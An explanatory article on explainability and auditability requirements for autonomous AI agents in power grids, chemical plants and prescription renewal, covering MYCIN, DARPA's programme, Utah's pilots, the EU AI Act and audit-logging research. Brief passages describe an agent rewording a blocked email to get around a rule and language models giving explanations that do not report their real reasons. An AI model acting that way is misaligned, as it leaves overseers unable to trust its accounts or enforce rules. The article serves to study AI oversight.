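# Explainable AI as a requirement for autonomous agents that replace human experts or control infrastructure

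## What does it mean to require that an autonomous agent explain itself?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make computer systems' decisions understandable to the people who use, check or are affected by them. Explanations are a convenience in most software, but they matter more when software acts by itself in place of a doctor, an engineer or a control-room operator. Some people hold that no system should have such a job unless it can explain what it does. This demand is about fifty years old, and it means different things depending on who wants the explanation and how they plan to use it.

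An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Its controller is the function that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In modern agents, this function is usually learned from data or by trial and error. An overseer is a person responsible for the agent's conduct, such as an operator on shift, an auditor, an investigator or a regulator. Automated systems still need overseers. Bainbridge (1983) quoted a 1975 observation that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve them.

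An explanation is an account, in terms its recipient understands, of why the agent acted as it did. A complete printout of a controller's arithmetic would not qualify for nearly all recipients, because they could not work out the reason for the controller's action from it.

### A decision on a power grid

A small invented grid makes the definitions concrete. A power station called West supplies a city through two substations, North and South. One route runs West–North–City, the other West–South–City, and a fifth line, the tie, joins North to South. Each line can safely carry 160 megawatts (MW). Electricity spreads over every path open to it, and more of it flows where a line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current) is lower. One evening the city draws 300 MW. The simplified calculation that engineers use for quick estimates gives these flows:

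| Line | Reactance (units) | Flow with tie closed | Flow with tie open |
|---|---|---|---|
| West–North | 1 | 180 MW | 150 MW |
| North–City | 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| West–South | 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| South–City | 1 | 180 MW | 150 MW |
| Tie (North to South) | 1 | 60 MW | 0 MW |

With the tie closed, two lines run 12.5% over their limit. An autonomous agent opens the tie, disconnecting it. The two routes now have equal reactance and share the load equally, so the overload disappears and nobody in the city loses power.

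To the operator on shift, this may look like a fault, because the grid was short of capacity and the agent disconnected a healthy line. The tie could have stayed closed if a gas plant beside the city had supplied 34 MW, at a price. Opening the tie also made the city's supply less secure. If West–North and South–City both fail now, the city loses power, whereas a closed tie would have left one path with room for 160 MW. The switching command on the operator's screen does not show whether any of this affected the decision.

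### Faithful explanations and readable machines

Suppose the screen also displays the message "Tie opened to relieve South–City." That may be why the controller opened it. But perhaps every overload in the training data came on a cold evening, and the controller learned to open the tie whenever the temperature drops and demand rises, whatever the flow on South–City. Both explanations fit tonight's action equally well. The difference would show on a warm evening with the same overload, when a controller that had learned the temperature and demand rule might do nothing.

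A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the decision. To be completely faithful, it must also let someone recompute the agent's behaviour, which is a much stricter requirement. The sentence on the screen could be true and still omit how large an overload has to be before the agent acts, or what the agent does when opening the tie would not be enough.

Engineers can get explanations in two ways. They can build a system that is interpretable by design, meaning that people can read the rules or calculations it uses to decide. If the grid agent ran on six short if-then rules, those rules would be a completely faithful explanation of how it works. Or they can take a system that wasn't built to be readable, such as a neural network with millions of numerical weights, and use another method to explain its decision afterward. The faithfulness of this post-hoc explanation needs its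 own test, because the method that produces it is separate from the system that made the decision.

### From the consulting room to the control room

MYCIN, a program that a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics, set the pattern for explanation in AI. It was an expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and chains them together to reach conclusions. The group wanted early on for MYCIN to explain its reasoning, though this was not the main focus of the original design. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the group's own account, traces the first working version to a debugging command called RULE, which displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group agreed that the same rule in English would show a physician why the program was asking a question. Then in 1973 Gorry, a researcher at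 M.I.T., published an essay arguing that a medical program must give its reasons in terms a physician can understand, so that an expert can find a wrong step and correct it. Within two years explanation had become a major focus of the project, and Randall Davis had replaced RULE with two commands, WHY and HOW.

The commands worked because MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal and recorded each step in a history tree. To identify an organism, it looked for if-then rules with conclusions about its identity. If a rule depended on a fact not yet established, finding that fact became a new subgoal, and so on until the program reached a fact that only the physician could supply. WHY moved up the tree towards the goal, and HOW moved down it towards the evidence.

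*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session with the program MYCIN in which the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the user types WHY, MYCIN displays its subgoal (finding the organism's category), the facts already established about the organism's stain, shape and need for oxygen, and the rule that depends on the answer: if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY displays the next goal up, which is to identify the organism. If the user types HOW about the oxygen finding, MYCIN displays the rule that produced it. For the stain, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question. MYCIN generated this English from templates. Programmers had composed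 every rule from a library of 60 building blocks, each with its own translation, so the program could also put newly added rules into English.

Few explanations since have been as faithful as these, because the rules that produced the conclusion also produced the text. But MYCIN did not store the medical mechanism behind a rule, so a student who asked why the hospital mattered was only shown the rule again. The group also found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the person asking already knew. Even so, a later survey of 200 physicians found that good explanation was their most important requirement for a program of this kind. Physicians carry the moral and legal responsibility for acting on advice. MYCIN only gave advice, so a physician could read its reasons and reject the advice before anything happened to the patient, whereas an autonomous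 agent may have acted before anyone reads its explanation.

Donald Michie, a Bletchley Park codebreaker who became a pioneer of British AI, extended the demand for explanation to systems that control infrastructure. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning. II* (1982), he wrote that nuclear power stations and air traffic control centres should not become "polluted with uncomprehended descriptions generated by their associated computing systems" (quoted in Ireson-Paine, *The Importance of Explainability*, 2024). *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) credits Michie with first recognising, in 1982, that people and machines may represent the same problem differently, an idea he tied to a "human window" of what people can follow.

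*The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984), a book for general readers, shows what a journal article on games had to do with nuclear power. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had computed a move for each of some four million positions in the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook, and stored the results in a table. The side with the queen should win, but when Thompson invited two International Masters to play that side against the table at a conference in 1977, they failed repeatedly. The defence looked bizarre to them because it kept separating the rook from its king, which every textbook forbids. They wanted to know the strategy behind it, but the only explanation available was that the move was in the table.

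Michie and Johnston then imagined a system of this kind running a factory, a transport network or an air defence. It does something as puzzling as separating king and rook in chess, and two supervisors have to decide whether it has broken down. An air traffic control system, for example, might send East Coast flights to Dallas for no visible reason. Michie and Johnston concluded that any responsible design must make the system's decisions "not only scrutable but refutable", so that a person can examine the grounds for a decision and reject it. They thought that authorities might one day refuse to certify systems too complex to follow.

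Michie and Johnston's evidence was weaker than their argument. Their main real case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where between 100 and 200 alarms went off in the first few minutes and a presidential commission blamed the operators' confusion. The operators had too much information, and no opaque machine was making decisions for them, so the accident is better evidence for clear displays than for agents that explain themselves. The book also left "little doubt" that computers would be unusable by the 1990s if designers carried on as they were, but computers remained usable. A narrower version of their claim holds up. They wanted explanation where a task is very complex or where lives or the economy depend on it, and they granted that opacity does no harm in tasks of low or moderate complexity.

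Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, made explanation on demand part of the definition of an expert system. A system that decides well but cannot explain itself "belongs to some other category", and Michie listed automatic control among those categories. So the profession at the time required explanations from programs that gave advice but not from programs that controlled things. Autonomous agents that replace experts can do either. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022), which takes up the control-room warning, drops the distinction and requires an explanation for every machine decision. The explanation counts as intelligible if a person is able to reject it as incomplete or incorrect.

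### DARPA and the neural networks

Explanation became an aim again when machine learning overtook expert systems. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the US Defense Department's research agency, described the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Early systems drew inferences over symbols that people could more or less read, so a trace of their steps could serve as an explanation. But they were expensive to build and broke down on real-world complexity. Learned models, which build their own internal representations, work better but are harder to explain.

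DARPA's programme started in 2017, with eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) defines explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. This is broader than what MYCIN offered, since the user should learn when to trust the system as well as why it acted as it did.

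DARPA funded work on both readable systems and post-hoc explanations. Under "interpretable models", it sought learning methods that produce models people can read directly, such as short lists of if-then rules. "Model induction" meant experimenting on a finished system from outside and fitting a readable approximation to its behaviour. "Deep explanation" meant changing neural networks, for example by training them to form features that people can name, or by training a second network to write explanations of the first. In its call for proposals, DARPA also suggested using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, though these may not match how the system actually reasoned.

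Half of the programme concerned autonomy, including controllers for simulated drones. In Gunning and Aha's scenario, the operator gets the explanation in a review after the mission and uses it to decide which tasks to delegate next. That is a real need, but an operator deciding whether to stop the machine now has a different one.

### Who the explanation is for

The grid operator has perhaps a few minutes to decide whether to close the tie again. The operator needs a short, immediate explanation of which line was in trouble, what will happen if the action is reversed, and whether anything suggests that a sensor or the agent itself has failed. A long explanation would not help, even if it were entirely accurate.

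An auditor or investigator comes weeks later, perhaps after a blackout, and has time to study the explanation. They need to establish what produced the decision, whether the agent followed the rules that applied to it and who was responsible, so a reassuring but unfaithful explanation does harm. An explanation of one decision may not be enough either. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review written for the DARPA programme, stresses the difference between local explanations, which cover a single decision, and global ones, which cover how the system works in general. Regulators mostly want global explanations. *Explainable AI (XAI); Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*, a set of DARPA slides by Turek, lists their needs as defensible patterns of decision and compliance with regulatory requirements.

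The person affected by a decision may also want an explanation. On the invented grid, that could be the owner of the gas plant, who lost a sale of 34 MW and suspects that the agent always passes the plant over. Mueller and colleagues relay four complaints that the computer scientist Ed Felten distinguished: an algorithm may be secret, too complex for a layperson to follow, unreasonable, or unjust. A simpler account of how the controller works addresses the complaint about complexity, but the owner wants a justification that can be checked against a contract or a standard of fairness, and contested if it fails.

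Developers want to find and fix faults. They can use numerical detail that other people would struggle to follow, and they can change the system in response. MYCIN's first explanation command was built for this purpose, and its builders continued to use the later commands to debug the program.

### What an explanation can look like

Attribution scores give each input a number for how much it contributed to a decision. The DARPA call cited a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. It alters the inputs of one case many times, records how the system's output changes, and fits to the results a simple weighted sum whose weights are the scores. For the grid agent, a high score for the flow on South–City and a score near zero for temperature would be evidence against the suspicion about cold evenings. The scores would not show how the controller uses the flow reading, and the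 fit holds only for conditions close to tonight's.

A contrastive answer explains why the agent chose one action over another. For example, the agent opened the tie instead of calling on the gas plant because opening the tie cleared the overload without using extra fuel. Above 320 MW of demand, opening the tie would not have cleared the overload, because each route would still have carried more than 160 MW, and the agent would have called on the plant. An engineer can check such an answer by rerunning the controller at increasing demand and seeing where its choice changes. MYCIN handled "why not" questions in a related way, by reporting what had prevented it from using the rules that would have led to the other conclusion. The weakness of contrastive answers is that somebody has to pick the alternative, and an answer about the gas plant does not explain why the agent left some other line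 closed.

Extracted rules describe an agent's behaviour over many situations. A separate program queries the controller thousands of times and fits a short list of rules to its responses, such as "if any line carries more than 160 MW and demand is below 320 MW, open the tie". An auditor can read the list and compare it with what the agent was supposed to do. But if the list matches the controller in 97 cases out of 100, it doesn't explain the other three, and those could well be the unusual cases under investigation. The list would account for every decision only if it ran the grid in place of the controller.

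To give an account of internal mechanism, researchers look inside the network for a quantity that tracks something recognisable, such as the loading of South–City. They then suppress that quantity and see whether the agent still opens the tie. If it doesn't, they have evidence that the quantity is a cause of the decision and not just correlated with it. Gunning and Aha describe one DARPA project of this type, in which the company Charles River Analytics searched a trained system for concepts that its users had defined, then ran experiments with each concept included or removed. Of all the forms of explanation, this has the best prospect of being completely faithful. It also takes the most expertise, and usually only a developer can read the first account it produces.

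Finally, an agent built on a language model can give reasons in its own words, either afterwards, in reply to a question, or in its reasoning trace, the text the model writes while working towards an answer or an action. Every recipient can read these reasons, and an operator can ask follow-up questions, which a table of scores doesn't allow. MYCIN, however, used templates to put into English the same rules it had used to reach its conclusions. A language model generates an explanation as it does any other text, and nothing in its construction guarantees that the sentence "Tie opened to relieve South–City" reports what made it open the tie.

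## Which agents already do such work, and what must they explain by law?

In March 2023 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa announced that ENEOS Materials, a maker of synthetic rubber, had formally adopted a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The controller sets the valves of a distillation column at a chemical plant. It has to keep the product pure and the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Operators had set the valves by hand because standard automatic control couldn't do this. The controller first ran the column for 35 days in early 2022.

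No person approves each valve movement, so the agent is fully autonomous. Yokogawa's evidence for trusting it was the column's behavior. The product stayed within specification through summer and winter, and steam use fell by 40% compared with manual control. If the agent fails, the operators can return to manual control.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions, a job doctors normally do. State and federal laws don't allow AI programs to do this. But Utah officials waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

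Utah and the company Doctronic signed a 12-month contract in October 2025, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Under its terms, patients prove their identity and photograph the label on their medicine. Doctronic's system checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent laboratory tests and whether the medicine is working. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

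In an April letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce explained that a physician approved every renewal in the state's AI prescription pilot before it went to a pharmacy. That describes phase one, which the agreement sets at 250 patients. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals itself and physicians review all of them afterwards. In phase three, they review 5–10% a month. The system becomes an autonomous agent only in phase two, so *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026), which appeared after the letter, was premature in describing the pilot as renewal without a doctor.

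Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in phase one in the summer, after the state published five months of results in May. TechTarget reported that the system had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, and that the reviewing physicians mostly agreed with its recommendations. But the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has started an independent review.

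*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the programme also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's system to agree with a physician on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

Patients and pharmacists using Doctronic's system can ask for a physician at any point, and the state office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The doctors' licensing board cannot stop the system. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused the next day, noting that the board has only an advisory role and that a physician was still reviewing every decision.

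Doctronic must tell patients that they are talking to an AI, how it will use their data and where to complain, but the agreement doesn't require it to explain its decisions. The agreement also exempts the system from a duty in Utah's telehealth law to keep medical records and make them available to the patient.

Doctronic promises to log every decision point, "ensuring full traceability of the clinical reasoning process". A log can show which checks the system made and what the patient answered, but it is much less clear that it would show why a language model accepted those answers. The state mainly receives counts of approvals and refusals, rates of agreement with physicians, complaints and a random sample of excerpts. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents,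 though an outside team had found vulnerabilities to deliberate manipulation by users.

### Compressed air and electricity

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-explained controller of this group, which was trained in simulation to run three compressors at a toolmaking plant. It decides how hard each compressor should work, and simpler controllers carry out its settings. It has never run a factory. In a test on recorded data from the plant, it used about 4% less energy than the existing controller on one representative day.

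Bezold and colleagues examined the controller in three ways. They held the pressure fixed, raised the forecast demand and saw that the controller turned on more compressors. They measured how much a small change in each input changed the output. They also used SHAP, an attribution method that compares a decision with a reference output and divides the difference among the inputs.

SHAP and the sensitivity measure both ranked air pressure as the most important input, as an engineer would hope, and the demand forecast usually came second. But in one set-up, SHAP ranked the current level of one compressor above the forecast, while the sensitivity measure ranked it below. Neither ranking explains why a particular compressor started at a particular moment. Bezold and colleagues want more research on rare and adversarial situations before anyone fully endorses such controllers for safety-critical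 systems.

In electricity supply, the documented uses of AI are mostly narrower than the agent on the invented grid. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as "increasingly proposed" for fields such as power systems and reports a gap between what real operation requires and what benchmarks test. Security agencies from the US, Australia and five other countries listed current and potential uses in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Predictive models typically work close to the equipment, where they spot anomalies, balance loads or forecast the grid's frequency, while language models usually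 stay in the business network.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, many of which are listed by use in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Some duties fall on the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, and others on the deployer, such as a grid company that uses it.

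Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes and monitor the system in use. Deployers must keep them for at least six months. Apart from a short list for remote biometric identification, Article 12 doesn't specify what a log must contain, and it doesn't mention reasons. On the invented grid, an entry such as "19:42, South–City at 180 MW, tie opened" might well be enough to comply.

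Article 13 comes closer to requiring an explanation for the overseer. A system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must cover its accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. They must also describe any features that help to explain an output, but only "where applicable", so a provider could argue that a system without such features complies. The article does not specify how much transparency an operator needs to interpret a switching command, and the technical standards that might settle this are late.

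Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it runs. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The grid operator would therefore need a way to close the tie again and switch the agent off. People may not be able to do all this in practice. The operator could have all these powers and still not know that the controller had learned to respond to cold evenings.

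Article 86 is the only one of the four that gives anyone a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86* covers people facing a decision that a deployer took on the basis of an Annex III system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is less than a faithful explanation of the system itself. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that an AI system scored them and that missed payments weighed most, without describing how the system arrived at the score.

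Article 86 excludes the infrastructure systems in point 2, so neither a household that loses power because of an agent's decision nor the owner of the gas plant has a right to an explanation under it. Other requirements still apply to high-risk infrastructure systems, but they serve the people who run or supervise the system. The operator must have logs, instructions and trained overseers with the authority to step in, and the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities.

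Like agents that control infrastructure, medical agents mostly fall outside Article 86's right to an explanation. A European version of Utah's system would probably count as a medical device, and the Act deals with medical devices under Annex I, which Article 86 doesn't cover.

### Later dates and a narrow gateway

These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027, chiefly because the standards weren't ready. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley notes that most of the high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, and that the EU will instead write requirements for it under its machinery law.

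The Act does not apply to infrastructure systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines. Public authorities must make their existing systems comply by 2 August 2030. A privately owned grid company could therefore install an agent in November 2027 and run it for years without the logs or stop controls that the Act requires for an agent installed a month later.

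The draft guidelines, on which the Commission consulted until 23 June 2026, also limit which infrastructure systems count as high-risk. The system must be a safety component, it must serve one of the sectors in point 2, and its deployer must be a "critical entity", a status that national authorities grant under a separate directive. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one company but not at another.

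Under the Commission's draft, a safety component directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. AI that monitors road traffic and adjusts the lights therefore counts as high-risk, while AI that only offers insights about traffic flow does not. In electricity, the draft includes systems that detect anomalies while monitoring grid stability or load distribution, but excludes those that forecast demand to optimise the grid if something else handles the core safety functions.

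The agent on the invented grid falls between these examples. It opened the tie to stop two lines from overheating, which looks like direct protection. But real lines usually have relays that disconnect them when the current gets too high, so the company could argue that the relays protect the lines and the agent only keeps power flowing cheaply. If that argument succeeded, Articles 12 to 14 would not apply to the agent, even though it can reconfigure a city's supply.

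The ENEOS controller would be further outside, since point 2 doesn't mention chemical plants.

### The court's reading of "meaningful information"

People in the EU can also seek an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what this right covers in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). The case began when a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

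The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. It could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

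The phrase "actually applied" appears to rule out an unfaithful post-hoc explanation, however plausible. The ruling thus requires an explanation that is faithful and that a layperson can follow, and it is hard to achieve both.

Under this ruling, if a medical agent refused to renew a prescription without any real human involvement, a European patient could ask which of their answers led to the refusal. A doctor's signature would not necessarily remove the right. In a 2023 case on credit scores, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it. But the right depends on personal data. The load on South–City isn't anyone's personal data, so the ruling does little for people who want an explanation of an agent's decisions about a power grid.

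### What the sector bodies ask for

CISA and its partners give more detailed guidance on infrastructure than the AI Act does, but their guidance is voluntary. They treat a lack of explainability as a practical risk, because engineers who can't follow a model's decisions find it harder to correct its errors, audit it or restore service. They advise operators to request clear documentation of how an AI system reached its outputs and to explore interpretable models "where possible". They also concede that it is "an open question" whether explainable-AI tools are good enough for operational technology.

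They say more bluntly that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because such models can fabricate plausible but false information. This advice is based on reliability, so it would still apply to a language model that explained itself well.

The rest of the guidance recommends other protections, such as limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also recommends a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control, and logs that distinguish the AI's actions from those of other machines and users. An operator who followed all these recommendations could quickly reverse a bad decision without learning why the AI made it.

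Aviation guidance treats explanation in more detail. A 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates explanations for pilots and controllers during operation from those for engineers and investigators. It also addresses when to give an explanation and how much detail the user needs. But the paper covers only systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan for AI distinguishes four levels of autonomy, from a machine that informs a human decision to one that decides with no human intervention. Under the plan, higher levels may need closer regulatory scrutiny. The plan concerns the regulator's own preparation and doesn't require explanations from AI used in nuclear plants.

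### Reasons, records or a stop button

| Source of the duty | What it mainly requires | Who can use it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Records of events | Providers, deployers, authorities | EU law |
| AI Act, Article 13 | General information, with help in explaining outputs "where applicable" | Deployers | EU law |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A person able to interpret, override and stop | Overseers on duty | EU law |
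| AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons for a decision | Affected people, except in infrastructure cases | EU law |
| GDPR after C-203/22 | Reasons for a decision | People whose data the system used | EU law |
| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | Records and physician review | The state office | Contract |
| CISA's guidance | Records and a person able to intervene, with reasons "where possible" | Infrastructure operators | Voluntary |

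The two binding duties to give reasons protect people who have been refused something, such as a loan or a phone contract. For control rooms, which worried Michie and Johnston most, the law requires records and a stop button. These meet the needs of the operator on shift, but after a blackout an investigator has to reconstruct the agent's reasons from whatever the provider designed the system to log.

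## What would full auditability require?

After a blackout on the invented grid, an investigator would want to know what the agent did, in what circumstances, why, and what it would have done in different circumstances. An agent is fully auditable only if the investigator can answer all four questions from the surviving evidence. Good records can establish much of what the agent did and in what circumstances. To determine why it acted and what it would otherwise have done, the investigator also needs some understanding of the agent, or at least a working copy of it.

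| Layer | On the invented grid | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent opened the tie at 19:42 | Switching commands, confirmed by the circuit breaker |
| Circumstances | Two lines carried 180 MW each, and a security check had passed | Measurements, checks, approvals, earlier attempts |
| Reasons | The agent reacted to the overload, or to the cold | A faithful explanation |
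| Alternatives | On a warm evening it would have done the same, or nothing | A copy of the controller and inputs to try on it |

Auditability in the usual, narrower sense means that enough trustworthy evidence survives to establish what an agent did, whether it followed the rules and who was responsible. An agent can meet that standard even if its reasons are unknown.

### Five conditions for a verdict

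Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, work out what the narrower standard demands of agents built on language models. They start from the verdict that an auditor should be able to reach about a single action, and write it as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Each part depends on a different condition:

| Part | Meaning | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | The action | Action recoverability | Opened the tie at 19:42 |
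| c | Its context | Lifecycle coverage | Two overloaded lines, one earlier attempt |
| ν | Comply or violate, under a stated rule | Rule checkability | Complied |
| r | The responsible component or chain | Responsibility attribution | The agent, acting on another system's forecast |
| σ | The protection on the record | Evidence integrity | Digital signature |

(Nian and colleagues say "policy checkability" where the table has "rule checkability".)

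Action recoverability has two measures, because a log can omit whole actions or omit details of the actions it lists. Suppose the agent operated 40 switches in a month, and an investigator needs four facts about each operation: which switch, when, whether the command was to open or close, and whether the switch moved. If the log lists all 40 operations but stores only the switch and the time, its action coverage rate is 100% and its record fidelity is 50%.

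Lifecycle coverage concerns whether the record includes retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails customer data. A rule blocks its first attempt, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or got around one after being blocked. Nian and colleagues measure both the share of phases recorded and the amount of activity in the missing phases, since a missing phase could contain one step or a thousand. They acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

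Several systems often share responsibility for an action. The grid agent might have acted on a demand forecast from a second agent, which took its temperatures from a weather service. If the log named only the system that sent the switching command, an investigator could not use it to trace the command back to the forecast or the weather data.

None of this helps if somebody has altered the log. Nian and colleagues grade protection against tampering from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can rewrite the entry for 19:42 unnoticed. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography links them. At level 2, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, a short code that changes if the text changes, so altering an entry breaks the links after it. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the log without relying on the system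 that produced it.

### A million entries and one missing field

A rule check has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to decide. Nian and colleagues prove that the verdict is undecidable if even one field the rule needs survives in none of the records that could help decide it. The proof takes one line, since a decision requires every needed field to appear somewhere in those records. They admit that the result isn't deep, but it has awkward consequences for log design.

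Suppose the grid company forbids its agent to open a line unless a security check has passed in the last five minutes. The check simulates the switching to confirm that the remaining lines can carry the load. To verify that the agent followed the rule, an auditor needs to know when the line was opened, and the time and result of the latest check before that.

The agent's log has an entry for every second, or more than a million in twelve days. Each entry records the time, the flow on all five lines, the demand, the temperature, any command and a status flag reading "last check: passed", but not when that check ran. Two different histories of the same evening could therefore produce the same log. In one, the check ran at 19:39, three minutes before the agent opened the tie, and the agent kept the rule. In the other, the check ran at 19:31, eleven minutes before, and the agent broke the rule.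 If earlier checks had also passed, the flag would read "passed" all evening in both histories.

No analysis of that log can distinguish the two histories. Ten million more entries of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would be identical in both histories, but one added field recording the time would. An auditor could sometimes infer the time, for example if the flag had changed from "failed" to "passed" between two dated entries. In that case the record already contained the time, so the proposition doesn't apply.

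So whoever designs the log has to know the rule first. If a regulator introduces the five-minute rule in June, it may be impossible to check the May logs against it. Investigators can't fix this later either. Nian and colleagues point out that a signature added after the event shows only that nobody has altered the log since it was signed.

### How practical are such records?

Nian and colleagues offer three sets of results, all from their own tools. They used a program called Agent Audit to scan the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and find out how far public software falls short. The program reported 617 security problems and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model.

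These are security faults rather than gaps in records. The argument is that a system with such faults is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but indirect. The count should also be treated with some caution. Only 134 findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. When the group ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

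The evidence on delay is better. A second program, Aegis, intercepts each call an agent makes to a tool and checks it against the rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed and hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and less than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Eight milliseconds would make no difference to a decision about the tie, so delay is a poor excuse for a grid company to keep bad logs. But Aegis is less reliable at recording who initiated an action than who carried it out.

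The last experiment tested whether text can be traced to the agent that wrote it when logs are missing. Nian and colleagues had several agents write a text together, using secret keys to slightly bias each agent's choice of words. Someone who holds the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of the text fragments correctly. In a test that stripped out every agent identifier, agent-level attribution was only 22–24%, compared with at most 4% for rival methods. An agent whose whole output is "open the tie" produces almost no text to carry a signal, so control rooms still need to keep logs.

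Nobody has yet combined the components of full auditability. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not audited any deployed system from start to finish and did not examine any commercial systems.

### From one action to a whole month

Regulators are more likely to face a general claim, such as "our agent never opens a line without a recent check", than a question about one switching operation. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) extends the framework to such claims. A claim is auditable if the company specifies four things before anyone reads the evidence: the rule and its version, the actions and period covered, the records to be used and who writes each one, and how to judge the claim from those records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable as it stands because it specifies none of these.

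To illustrate the method, suppose a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao turns this into the claim that every such email with an attachment in March fell within a permission that a person had granted beforehand on a separate server. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded that a user clicked to confirm, but the server's complete log holds no permission. That email contradicts the claim for the whole month. For another email, the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving data. The verdict for that email is undecidable because a permission may have existed.

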